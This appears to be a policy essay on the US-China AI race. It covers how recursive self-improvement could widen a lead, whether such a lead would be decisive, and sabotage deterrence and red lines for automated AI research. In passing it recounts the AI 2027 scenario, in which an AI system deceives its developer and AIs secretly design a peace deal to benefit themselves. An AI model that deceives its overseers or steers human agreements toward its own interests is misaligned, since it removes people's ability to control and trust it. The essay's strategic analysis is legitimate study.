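The spread of reasoning models is an encouraging precedent for followers. Epoch AI found that after these models appeared, the best scores rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without the technique. The American company OpenAI was the first to use the technique, but the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months after OpenAI's first, in January 2025. R1 scored only about three points lower on the Epoch index than OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024.

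If the illustration also includes leakage that closes 10 per cent of the gap each month, a follower that starts six months behind can begin its own recursion after about 2.4 months. The gap then peaks at 24 months instead of 60. Once both sides are running ten times as fast, continued leakage halves the gap about every seven months.

A recursion might leak much less information than this. OpenAI sold access to its reasoning models, so rivals could study their behavior. A company that kept its best systems for internal research would publish no papers about them and give outsiders no answers to train on. Leakage could stop just as the leader's progress accelerated, and its lead in time would then grow.

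Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from RAND, worked out more formally when a lead fades and when it feeds itself. The model has two economic blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, in how widely they deploy it and in their hardware. In simplified form, the equation for the quality gap is:

rate of change of quality gap = φ + λ × (quality gap) + β × (deployment gap)

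The constant φ is any steady advantage the leader has in making progress. The sign of λ determines how the size of the gap affects its growth. If λ is negative, the follower catches up faster the further behind it is, as it would when ideas spread. If λ is positive, the leader pulls away faster as the gap grows, which corresponds to an intelligence explosion. The coefficient β measures how much the leader learns from having its AI in wider use.

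A lead can also grow without an intelligence explosion. Better AI encourages wider use, and wider use provides experience that improves the AI. Suppose that without this feedback, the leader's advantage in quality would shrink by 10 per cent a year and its advantage in deployment by 20 per cent. If hardware is plentiful, both advantages still grow indefinitely when the effect of quality on deployment, multiplied by the effect of deployment on quality, exceeds 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The leader can then spend its higher income on more chips and extend its lead further.

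Sytsma ran thousands of simulations that varied these quantities widely, because nobody knows their true values. In some, diffusion and slow investment eroded the lead, while in others a modest lead compounded into extreme economic dominance. The follower did much better if it responded while the gap was small, and intervening generally had little effect once an intelligence explosion was under way.

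The simulations show that either outcome is possible, but not which is more likely. They also assume that AI can replace human workers completely and that it stays under control. Sytsma measures the lead in income, which may take years to diverge, but a rival considering sabotage would also watch for military consequences.

### The American lead over China in 2026

Estimates made in 2026 put the American lead at between almost nothing and about nine months. Much of the disagreement arises because the estimates compare different things.

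The most detailed estimate of the American lead comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated by then, and found it about eight months behind the leading American models. It performed similarly to OpenAI's GPT-5, which was released about eight months earlier.

CAISI's method assigns each model an ability, θ, and each benchmark task a difficulty, δ. The probability that a model solves a task depends on θ − δ, and is one half when the two are equal. CAISI estimated these values from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then compared the dates on which American and Chinese models reached the same ability.

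On the resulting scale, a 200-point lead means three times the odds of solving a given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had roughly twelve times the odds. The gap varied a lot between subjects. On one mathematics test, GPT-5.5 scored 100 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 per cent. On a private software test that involved rewriting tools in a different programming language, they scored 78 and 44 per cent.

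DeepSeek's own results suggest a much smaller lead. According to CAISI, those results show V4 Pro performing about as well as American models released about two months earlier. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, and some of them were not public, which makes it harder for a developer to tune a model to the test. CAISI belongs to one of the two governments in the race, so it is not disinterested, but its figure deserves more weight than DeepSeek's.

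Epoch AI independently reached a similar figure. It found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, scored 144.6 on the Epoch index in December 2025, about the same as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at the end of March 2025. The score has a margin of error of about three points either way, equivalent to two or three months of progress at 14 points a year.

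By contrast, the 2026 edition of Stanford University's *AI Index*, as quoted by Business Today (2026), concludes that the performance gap has "effectively closed", and that American and Chinese models have traded the lead several times since early 2025. In March 2026 the best American model was ahead by 2.7 per cent. The state-owned newspaper China Daily put the difference at around 3 per cent that October, the lowest on record (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026).

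These percentages compare scores, so they don't contradict a lead of several months. On the Epoch index, seven months of progress at the usual pace is about eight points, or roughly 5 per cent of a score of 150. Describing that lead as 5 per cent makes the models sound nearly equal. A percentage also depends on where the scale starts, and a test on which every good model scores above 90 per cent can show only small differences between them.

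The lead may be wider in cyberattack skills. The British and American governments' AI testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, compared Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with the leading American models in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5. On another test, the American models achieved the most serious kind of software break-in on an average of 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 achieved it on none. These results are preliminary and come from a small set of tests, and the assessment did not convert them into a lag in months.

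Several of the strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese, so comparing open-weight models with closed ones provides some indirect evidence. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind on cybersecurity. Across all subjects, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

That four-month lag corresponds to an average gap of eight points. At the earlier rate of 14 points a year, a model would need about seven months to gain eight points, so the leading models have evidently been improving faster in 2026. An analyst who compared only the lags in months might conclude that the open models were closer than a seven-month lag would have left them in 2025, even though the gap in points would be almost the same.

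The American lead could grow again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. If AI progress sped up tenfold, a nine-month lead would equal 90 months of progress at the earlier pace.

### Unreleased models

These figures are all based on models that the testers could use. A recursion would probably begin with models that only their developer could use, and one developer's lead over another in those models may be larger or smaller.

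The difference depends on how long each side waits before releasing a model:

lead between unreleased models = lead between public models + leader's delay − follower's delay

If American companies held their best models back for six months and Chinese companies for one, a lead of eight months in public releases would mean a real lead of 13. If those delays were swapped, the real lead would be only three months. The delays can also change, because a company that finds its newest model extremely useful for research has a reason to keep it from competitors. The public record may therefore be most misleading near the start of a recursion, and intelligence services would have to look inside the companies to learn the real lead.

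General benchmarks may also measure the wrong ability. The lead that matters for a recursion is how much sooner the leader's AI can do research without people than the follower's AI can. None of CAISI's five subjects is AI research. A model that equals its rival in mathematics might be much worse at choosing experiments, and a model with a lower overall score might be the first to do research without people because its developer trained it for that work.

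The recursion multiplies any error in the measured lead. DeepSeek's estimate of two months and CAISI's estimate of eight differ by six months, which hardly matters when both sides are moving at the ordinary pace. After a tenfold speed-up, those estimates imply peak gaps of 20 and 80 months of progress at the ordinary pace.

### A small lead as a reason for sabotage

Wildeford and Delaney wrote in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025) that China was "only about six months behind", and later measurements have been fairly close to that figure. They used it to question whether superintelligence would let one country dominate the world. They reasoned that if capabilities kept advancing at a manageable pace, without a sudden jump, a large lead might never develop.

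Their argument therefore depends on the speed-up *s* as well as the six-month lead. If *s* is close to 1, a six-month lead remains a six-month gap, and the follower has plenty of time to adapt. If *s* is 10, the same lead produces the five-year gap they doubted would appear. Evidence that China is close behind today supports their estimate of *L* but not any particular value of *s*.

In a reply posted under the article, a commenter defending MAIM conceded that the United States and China would have less reason to sabotage each other if the capability gap were sure to stay small throughout the development of superintelligence. But the commenter argued that progress might accelerate, and a country only slightly ahead in time could then end up far ahead in capability. A rival would probably consider that gap worth acting on.

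The reply helps explain why a state might attack a rival that was only slightly ahead. It also makes a close race much less reassuring for anyone relying on deterrence. Under a tenfold speed-up, a six-month lead becomes a one-year gap in about three weeks, so the state that is behind can't wait until the gap is alarming to start preparing. To act while the gap is still small, it must predict how fast the recursion will go, even though no state has yet seen one happen.

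## Whether a lead of months would be decisive

A five-year gap in AI capability threatens a rival government only if the leader can turn it into power that the rival can't resist. In some well-known forecasts, a leader could do this with a lead of perhaps only a few months. Sceptics doubt that such a short lead could be decisive, especially against a country with nuclear weapons.

### The lead in *Situational Awareness*

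Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early case for the first view in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. If takeoff is fast, he finds it plausible that a lead of "mere months" would be decisive, because the leader might have substantially superhuman AI while the follower's was still roughly human-level.

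Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army in 1991 and plenty of time to dig in, but the ground war lasted only 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, mostly in unglamorous equipment like guided munitions and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, more than ten times the ordinary pace. At ten times the ordinary pace, a two-year lead is worth 20 years of progress, so his comparison with Iraq is roughly valid for a lead of two years.

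It doesn't work for a lead of months, because by the same measure a six-month lead would need a 40-fold speed-up to be worth 20 years, and a two-month lead would need a 120-fold one. Even these figures favor the leader, since they leave out any delay between AI systems designing new weapons and armies acquiring them. Aschenbrenner makes a different case for months, which he qualifies with "perhaps". He suggests that the first superintelligences might win on their own before anyone had rebuilt an army around them, by shutting down a rival's forces through hacking, designing biological weapons, or directing a fairly small swarm of drones that threatened every opposing leader with death.

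Aschenbrenner expects China to see the American lead quite clearly, because he considers American AI companies easy to infiltrate. China could steal their algorithms or a finished model, start its own recursion and, if it took fewer precautions, overtake the United States. In a footnote written the year before *Superintelligence Strategy*, he also foresaw sabotage. He describes a limited window before the leader becomes impossible to catch, in which everyone else has a strong incentive to disable its datacentres.

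However, he reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to Hendrycks and colleagues. He wants the United States to lock down its laboratories, build a lead of about two years and offer China a deal once an American victory is certain. The offer is meant partly to prevent a last-ditch attack. But a government that has just learned it is about to lose permanently has as strong a reason to attack as it will ever have, and it would have no way to hold the winner to the deal afterwards.

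### The lead in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues (2025), is a forecast told as a month-by-month story. OpenBrain, an invented American company, leads its American competitors by three to nine months. In mid-2026 it is about six months ahead of DeepCent, an invented Chinese company. China steals one of OpenBrain's models in February 2027, and by August OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent is down to two months.

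In the story, AI makes OpenBrain's algorithms improve three times as fast as usual in January 2027, 10 times in June, 25 times in August and 50 times in September. Overall AI progress speeds up less, because better algorithms account for only about half of ordinary progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which keeps growing at the usual rate. Kokotajlo and colleagues therefore estimate that when algorithms improve 10 times as fast, overall progress is about five times as fast. On the same reasoning, overall progress in August is about 13 times as fast, so OpenBrain's two-month lead that month is worth roughly one to two years of ordinary progress. The gap is still widening then, because China has fewer chips and its algorithms are improving only 10 times as fast as usual.

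China follows most of this through spies inside OpenBrain. The active part of the theft takes less than two hours, and co-author Scott Alexander calls the result "near-parity" in *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. American security catches the last Chinese spy in August 2027. China has already learned the plans for OpenBrain's next system, but it can no longer observe the company just as the multiplier is about to double.

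China's leaders discuss another theft, and hawks among them urge action against Taiwan, where one company makes most American AI chips. China never bombs an American datacentre. The story has two endings. In one, China is three months behind in November and offers large concessions for a pause, but the American president refuses because his side is winning. In the other, OpenBrain stops to deal with an AI system that has been deceiving it, and the Chinese catch up. China then considers war, because the Americans still have five times as much computing power and will soon pull ahead again. Kokotajlo and colleagues cite *Superintelligence Strategy* at this point. The two governments spend December 2027 weighing war, a treaty and a joint project, but do none of them.

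In the story, the side in the lead carries out the first serious sabotage. After the theft, the American president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little immediate damage because China has moved 40 per cent of its AI computing power to a site cut off from outside networks.

The story shows governments acting on the fear that a lead of a few months will be decisive, but it doesn't show that such a lead would be. American defence officials wonder whether a six-month lead could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless", but they never find out. In the ending where the race continues, America's lead never brings it the conquest that China feared. Both countries arm themselves throughout 2028 and make peace in 2029, under a deal that their AI systems have secretly designed to benefit themselves.

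In notes added to the forecast during 2025, its authors made their median date for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers a year and a half later, and stressed that 2027 had only ever been their single most likely year. They didn't change the leads. In a 2026 sequel, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, their organisation, the AI Futures Project, shortened one lead by placing two American competitors only one month behind OpenBrain, because several companies seemed to be competing closely for first place at the start of that year. This complicates sabotage, since an attacker that disabled OpenBrain would hand the American lead to a company almost as advanced. The shorter lead doesn't by itself bring China any closer.

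### A shared premise

| Work | Time lead | Speed-up | What the rival sees and does |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | One to three years, or months if takeoff is fast | A century of military progress in under a decade | Sees it through spies. Steals algorithms or models, and has an incentive to attack datacentres |
| *AI 2027* | Six months, later two to three | 3 to 50 times during 2027, for algorithms only | Sees it through spies until August 2027. Steals a model, seeks a treaty and considers war |
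| *Superintelligence Strategy* | No figure | Ten times, as an example | Sees it through spies and satellites. Sabotages the project before it is complete |

All these writers believe that a recursion could give one country dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues think that even a moderately fast recursion, short of an explosive one, could outpace rivals and leave the first country ahead for years or indefinitely.

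The three accounts disagree about whether a rival would act in time. Aschenbrenner thinks a well-guarded leader can get far enough ahead to dictate terms. Kokotajlo and colleagues portray a rival that knows roughly what is happening but hesitates, while Hendrycks and colleagues expect the rival to strike. Kokotajlo and colleagues' story draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, which provide a little evidence for hesitation, but players in a game don't face the consequences that a government would.

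Alexander takes the possibility of an attack seriously in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. He writes that if the United States were on track to reach superintelligence three months before China, the Chinese government might have to choose between accepting defeat and doing something drastic, such as bombing American datacentres. He thinks that at best this would push both sides into a deal. The rival's response is therefore an open question even among people who accept the premise and worked on the same scenario.

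### Superintelligence in small steps

Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND and one of Rehman's co-authors, rejects the premise. He argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026) that superintelligence will emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", probably over a longer period than its keenest advocates expect. If so, there will be no single moment when one country can impose its will on the rest.

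He also expects progress to be uneven. AI will surpass people in some fields long before others, and he doubts that great intelligence will bring proportionate gains in biology, scientific discovery or strategic decision-making, where many causes interact and chance plays a large part. He thinks that reaching superintelligence will probably take new ways of training models, beyond those behind today's language models, which would make its arrival more uneven still. A country might therefore be far ahead in one field and level in another, without the all-round superiority that would let it dominate. (He would have governments prepare for the resulting dangers by making their societies more resilient, and drop the threat of sabotage.)

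But small steps can be quick. In *AI 2027*, each system is a recognisable improvement on the one before, yet getting from a superhuman programmer to superintelligence takes only nine months. Even a thousand steps would fit into that time at three or four a day. Mazarr's argument holds only if the process is long as well as gradual. He judges that it will be long, but he gives no estimate of its length and no mechanism that would keep progress slow once AI systems were doing the research.

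Uneven progress across fields isn't wholly reassuring either, because it matters which fields advance first. AI that was mediocre at biology but unmatched at hacking could still badly frighten a rival government. In the British and American tests of Kimi K3, the American lead was especially large at the most serious kind of software break-in.

Hendrycks and Khoja replied to Wildeford and Delaney that a recursion could carry the leader far ahead, and that reply applies to Mazarr too. If they are right, rivals can infer little from a record of steady progress before a recursion about what comes after it. This is a fair objection to extrapolating from the earlier years, but it doesn't show that a recursion would be quick. On that point, Hendrycks and Khoja mostly argue that no state could safely assume it wouldn't be.

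That argument is about what governments believe, and Mazarr concedes that a state expecting a sudden, all-or-nothing shift in power might attack a rival's AI industry even if the expectation was wrong. When he wrote, he saw little sign of such fears. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there, and according to most reports, Chinese experts saw the competition as gradual and thought using AI widely mattered as much as having the best model. Hendrycks and Khoja assume instead that Chinese analysts are as alert to the danger as American ones. Mazarr has the better evidence for the present, but he admits that one clear and profound threshold could change everyone's mind.

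Hendrycks and colleagues describe a lead that isn't decisive as one possible result of an American Manhattan Project for AI. In this scenario, the United States outpaces China and keeps control of its recursion, in which AI systems develop better AI, but reaches neither superintelligence nor a decisive weapon. The balance of power hardly changes, and Beijing still treats the attempt as a severe escalation.

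### Whether nuclear forces would survive

A country that can still destroy its enemy's cities is hard to dominate, however far behind it is in AI. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, therefore say that a state has a decisive strategic advantage only if it can reduce the harm it expects from retaliation to a level it would accept, which requires several demanding technical conditions to hold at once. They cite Coates, who finds it unlikely that even being the only state with advanced AI would be enough.

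Some simple arithmetic shows why the test is hard to pass. Suppose a country has *N* nuclear warheads, a surprise attack destroys a fraction *p* of them, and missile defences stop a fraction *q* of the rest when the country fires back:

warheads that arrive = *N* × (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*)

If an attack destroys 95 per cent of a country's 500 warheads and a defence stops 90 per cent of the remainder, two or three still arrive. If both figures rise to 99 per cent, the expected number falls to 0.05, or about a one-in-twenty chance that a warhead gets through. The attacker would have to trust those percentages without ever having rehearsed the attack, and a single submarine that its sensors had missed could invalidate them. It has to be sure that practically every weapon fails at one of Wohlstetter's hurdles.

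Aschenbrenner believes that superintelligence could do this. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, he imagines sensors that expose submarines and mobile launchers. He adds millions of mouse-sized drones that would slip into enemy territory and sabotage its nuclear forces, and robot factories that would build thousands of interceptors for every remaining missile. As a sign of what superior technology can already do, he cites an Iranian attack in which Israel and its allies reportedly stopped 99 per cent of 300 missiles. The other 1 per cent is three missiles, which could have destroyed three cities if they had carried nuclear warheads.

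Delaney (2025), who had earlier questioned MAIM with Wildeford, gives nuclear weapons as the main reason to doubt that superintelligence would disempower a rival in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. A country can protect its nuclear command systems from hackers by cutting them off from outside networks. An attacker might use tiny drones to block the launchers with small explosions, but he thinks the drones would be unlikely to reach every launcher, and dozens of warheads might survive. Hendrycks and colleagues offer some historical support, noting that the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme of the Cold War, never produced an impermeable shield despite heavy spending.

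None of this proves that an early superintelligence would fail. Both sides are guessing about machines that nobody has built, and a system much cleverer than its opponents might find a method nobody has proposed. But the attacker's task is very hard, and a lead of a few months gives it little time to develop, build and position what it needs. Hendrycks and Khoja claim only that a state with sole possession of superintelligence "might even undermine nuclear deterrence altogether". That may be enough for their argument, which needs rivals to fear losing their deterrent. Rivals could fear this well before anyone was able to make it happen.

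Delaney estimates a chance of about 70 per cent that China would expect, rightly or wrongly, to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone developed superintelligence. By this he means either that the Communist Party would lose power or that China would cease to be a great power.

Nuclear weapons protect much better against the first of these outcomes than against the second. They deter invasion, but a country would struggle to convince a rival that it would start a nuclear war over the rival's economy growing several times as fast as its own, or over the rival's conventional forces becoming unbeatable. Hendrycks and colleagues' "subnuclear dominance" is a condition of this sort. If rivals thought that their nuclear forces would survive, they would still fear a large lead, but for their rank in the world rather than their existence. A government might well accept a war to preserve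 its existence, but it is less clear that it would accept one to remain a great power.

The leader might also choose not to use its advantage. Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage, with which a state is almost certain to get its way, from an overwhelming one, with which it does so while losing almost nothing. A United States with only a decisive advantage might leave China alone, because a confrontation would use up resources and disrupt trade, and a few surviving Chinese warheads could still reach American cities. China could hardly count on this restraint in advance, but the possibility weakens the assumption that the first country to reach superintelligence would immediately try to subdue the others.

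### Following fast

A follower that keeps catching up never faces a decisive lead. Delaney thinks China might prefer this to sabotage, especially if takeoff was fairly slow or if Chinese spies could keep stealing models well into a recursion. Patell and Guest likewise observe that adversaries might see an American advantage as temporary, because they expected to catch up in AI or gain an advantage elsewhere. They would then need to get through a few dangerous years, and could do so without a war.

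Theft is the quickest way to catch up, because a stolen model puts the thief where the leader was when it made that version. In the comments under Wildeford and Delaney's article, the defender of MAIM called theft a kind of maiming attack, since it shrinks the gap between the two countries just as destroying a datacentre would. Hendrycks and colleagues also include stolen models on their escalation ladder. For a government that mainly fears domination, theft is more attractive than bombing because it weakens the leader's position and also gives the thief a useful model.

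Stealing the leading model would be the worst choice for a government that feared losing control of AI, because it would create a second dangerous project. The thief would also need chips to run the model. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent works at only half OpenBrain's pace six months after the theft, mainly because it lacks computing power, and the gap opens again. OpenBrain also tightens its security in response, so China can't repeat the theft. Delaney also raises the problem of chips and concedes that China might fail to keep up even with identical models.

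His strongest reply to the idea of fast following is that a country far enough ahead in AI could first interfere with its rivals' AI projects, and then build up its economic, industrial and military advantages. He thinks those advantages could grow a great deal, since chip production and algorithms could both still improve by many orders of magnitude.

This makes it much easier for a lead to be decisive. On this account, the leader only has to stop a nuclear-armed rival's AI developers from catching up, perhaps by hacking their datacentres, and can then take years to defeat the rival itself. A lead of months might be long enough to stop the developers. The leader would then be the one carrying out the sabotage, and its victim would have to choose between tolerating it and escalating, the same choice that other states face under MAIM. *AI 2027* describes a milder case. In the ending where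 OpenBrain slows down, American cyberattacks and the precautions they force on DeepCent slow the Chinese project by about 25 per cent but don't stop it.

### From discovery to weapons

An invention has no military value until somebody builds it and learns to use it. Mazarr expects many of advanced AI's advantages to take years to arrive, because scientists have to validate discoveries and factories have to produce goods. A lead of a few months looks small compared with that delay.

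The forecasters who take short leads most seriously also allow time for turning superintelligence into military power. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives in December 2027. The United States and China spend 2028 building factories, and by the end of that year they are producing a combined million robots a month. New weapons become plentiful only in 2029. Aschenbrenner thinks older militaries would be hopelessly outclassed "within a matter of years".

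The delay between developing an AI and building a weapon with it doesn't shorten the time for which only the leader has the weapon. Suppose two countries each need 18 months to get from a certain level of AI to a working missile defence, and one is six months behind the other. The leader still has the only missile defence for six months, starting 18 months after it reaches that level of AI. But the delay gives the rival time to see the factories going up and prepare for what they will produce. The rival might build more missiles, or put its nuclear forces on higher alert, which is quick and cheap but makes an accidental war more likely.

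If superintelligence took a year or more to yield usable weapons, a rival that missed the recursion would also have a second chance to attack, which helps the case for deterrence by sabotage. But once the designs existed, destroying the datacentre that produced them would achieve less, and the rival would have to attack factories, launch sites and stored copies of the plans. That looks much more like ordinary war than tampering with a training run does.

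Some weapons need little or no manufacturing. A system that is superhuman at hacking can be used as soon as it exists, which is why hacking comes first on Aschenbrenner's list of ways a lead of months might be enough. The claim that a short lead could be decisive depends heavily on such weapons. If the leader could disarm a nuclear power or shut down its AI industry with software alone, it wouldn't have to wait for weapons to be built, and a lead of weeks might be enough. It is doubtful that software could disarm a nuclear power, because nuclear command systems are isolated. Shutting down its AI industry would be easier, though a rival that expected such an attack could isolate its datacentres too, as China does in *AI 2027*.

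### What sabotage requires of a lead

If no lead is decisive, the main motive for sabotage weakens. A government that agreed with Mazarr would still dislike being behind, but it could tolerate a six-month lag as countries tolerate other military disadvantages, and it would be foolish to risk a war to close the gap. Its only remaining reason for sabotage would be the fear that a rival might lose control of its AI.

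Sabotage comes too late if a lead is decisive immediately. Rehman, Mazarr and their co-author had raised this objection to MAIM, and Mazarr repeats it, arguing that a country that reaches superintelligence before anyone attacks it can stop its rival from carrying out a threatened attack. Delaney describes a trade-off in takeoff speed, in which too fast a takeoff surprises China but too slow a takeoff may never give the United States a decisive advantage. He thinks a takeoff lasting months to years falls in between and would probably leave China time to notice and respond.

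Whether a lead of months becomes decisive, and how soon, depends on how large a gap the leader needs for dominance. With a six-month lead and a tenfold speed-up on both sides, the gap peaks at five years of ordinary progress. The leader reaches a two-year gap two months after its recursion begins, and a four-year gap between four and five months after. If dominance requires a ten-year gap, the lead never becomes decisive.

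In this example, the gap stops growing at month six, so a lead that isn't decisive by then never will be. Counted from the start of the recursion, the rival's deadline can't be later than the length of the lead. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to deter a close race. A short lead is less likely to become decisive, but if it does, it will do so quickly. With the two-month lead in *AI 2027*, the rival would have at most two months.

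Other assumptions would move the deadline. If the follower had fewer chips, or the recursion kept accelerating, the lead might become decisive after month six. The time needed to build weapons would give the rival even more time. But the deadline would come sooner if the leader needed only a small gap to secure its datacentres against attack.

A government that wanted more time could attack before the recursion started. The leader would then be only the original six months ahead and would not yet have done anything its rival wasn't also trying to do.

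## What would count as crossing the line

A threat of sabotage needs a trigger, and Hendrycks and colleagues propose the start of an intelligence recursion as that trigger. In a post on X that MIRI quotes, Hendrycks described the line as a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. Hendrycks and Khoja write that disrupting such a fleet "would clearly be warranted".

The original paper also includes a much looser trigger, under which a state should expect sabotage if any rival believes that the state's project poses "an unacceptable risk". A developer can know whether it is running a recursion, but it can't know what its rivals believe, so this looser trigger gives it little idea of where to stop.

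### Seven conditions for deterrence

In his essay for MIRI, David Abecassis gives seven conditions for a deterrent threat to work:

1. A state cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The deterring state can monitor the line.
3. It can communicate the line clearly.
4. Its ability to carry out the threat is credible.
5. Its will to do so is credible.
6. The threatened harm outweighs the possible gain.
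7. The state it wants to deter responds to costs and benefits.

Abecassis considers the lack of a good red line the main problem with MAIM. He compares MAIM with American efforts to deter China from invading Taiwan. The United States is deliberately vague about how it would respond, but the line itself is an unmistakable large-scale attack, which China would have to launch to take the island by force.

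### Gaining the advantage without a recursion

A state might get most of the benefit of a recursion while people still did some of the research. Suppose AI takes over a fraction *f* of the work and does it almost instantly, while people do the rest at their usual pace:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − *f*)

Research could go at most twice as fast if AI did half the work, ten times as fast if it did 90 per cent, and a hundred times as fast if it did 99 per cent. Real speed-ups would be smaller, because AI systems take time to work and experiments need chips. But the tenfold speed-up that turns a six-month lead into a five-year gap doesn't strictly require full autonomy. A state could reach it with people still doing up to a tenth of the work, and could truthfully deny having crossed a line set at full autonomy.

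METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, made a related criticism of an Anthropic risk report. It said the company's argument missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

The formula also partly justifies drawing the line at full autonomy. Automating the first 90 per cent of the work multiplies the pace by ten, and automating the next nine per cent multiplies it by ten again, so the danger grows fastest close to full autonomy. But a rival who waits until then will have very little time left to respond. Abecassis calls this "as late in the game as one could possibly react". He worries that AI systems doing acceptable work, such as writing software, could quickly switch to building a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal.

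### Coding ability and research ability

Rivals could try to gain time by drawing the line at the ability to run a recursion, before anyone uses it. Abecassis objects that developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do. A model can also improve a good deal after its main training, through further training or better software around it, so a test result may be out of date within months.

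The third difficulty is that AI research consists largely of programming. A company that trains a model to write better software for its customers will probably also make it better at AI research, even unintentionally. A line based on research ability would therefore have to cover the best general-purpose models. That conflicts with the proposal's promise that states can keep developing useful AI and competing with one another.

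Hendrycks's version avoids some of this by forbidding a use of AI. In the comments under Wildeford and Delaney's article, the defender of MAIM stresses that the line is an "application" of AI, namely the fleet of automated researchers. On this view, a company may own a model that could run a recursion, as long as it doesn't set thousands of copies to work on one. The rule is coherent, but a company that owns such a model could break it without building anything more.

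### Small steps

Wildeford and Delaney contrast this with nuclear deterrence, where the line is a nuclear attack. They think the line against building a bomb, which applies to countries outside the recognised nuclear powers, is also fairly clear and visible. AI development has no equivalent event, so a state can advance by steps too small to justify a response. Wildeford, Delaney and Abecassis all call this tactic "salami slicing".

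A company could cross the line without intending to, by giving its AI systems slightly more of the work each month as they improve. The rule is also hard to state precisely. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a case at Anthropic in which its model Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The work wasn't fully autonomous because a person was involved, but it would be in practice if the engineer approved every such request without reading it.

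### Testing the line on OpenAI's figures

OpenAI has published detailed figures on the automation of its own research, most recently in *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026). The company estimated that in October its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, completed 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. According to The Rundown AI, the success rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13 to 35 per cent over the same period.

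These are percentages of the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so they don't mean that AI did 46 per cent of OpenAI's research. The mix of tasks also changed, and part of the rise may reflect researchers learning which tasks to delegate. Results varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

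People still had the larger say in what to research. The researchers OpenAI interviewed credited humans with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said Codex, the company's coding tool, had helped produce key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. A separate OpenAI report from September, *Research acceleration* (2026), stated that people set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

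A recursion would also require agents to complete long projects, which a few failures can ruin. If a project consists of five tasks in a row and an agent completes each one 46 per cent of the time, it finishes the project about 2 per cent of the time (0.46⁵). At 90 per cent per task, it finishes 59 per cent of the time. The model is crude because real agents can retry and the difficulty of one task may be related to that of the next. But it suggests that a fairly steady rise in the published figures could produce a sudden rise in agents' ability to work alone.

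A rival government reading all this could have picked any of several dates on which to act:

| Possible trigger | Date | Reason to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents run for more hours in total than its researchers work | Around June 2026 | Hours of activity reveal little about results |
| OpenAI announces that it has an automated "research intern" | September 2026 | The intern does well-defined tasks under human direction |
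| Agents complete nearly half of the delegated two-to-four-hour tasks | October 2026 | People choose the tasks and supply most of the ideas |
| Agents complete about 90 per cent of those tasks | May to December 2027, if the trend continues | Longer projects may still need people |
| OpenAI has an automated AI researcher | March 2028, its target | The researcher is meant to work under human supervision |

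The range for 2027 comes from extending the trend in two ways. If the success rate doubles again in seven months, it reaches 92 per cent in May. If it keeps rising by 3.3 percentage points a month, it reaches 90 per cent around December. Neither is a serious forecast, but the two dates are seven months apart, which is about the length of the American lead over China.

Taken literally, Hendrycks's line gives no reason to attack on any date in 2026. It might not give one in March 2028 either, because OpenAI's goal is a system that works under human supervision. A rival that wanted to act earlier would have had trouble choosing a month. Between March and October, the success rate on the shorter tasks rose by an average of about three percentage points a month, and a government could not easily justify bombing a datacentre over a gain that small. The sensible response in November 2026 was to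 prepare and demand talks, because an attack would have hit a company that still depended on its researchers, but the same reasoning could apply in each of the following months.

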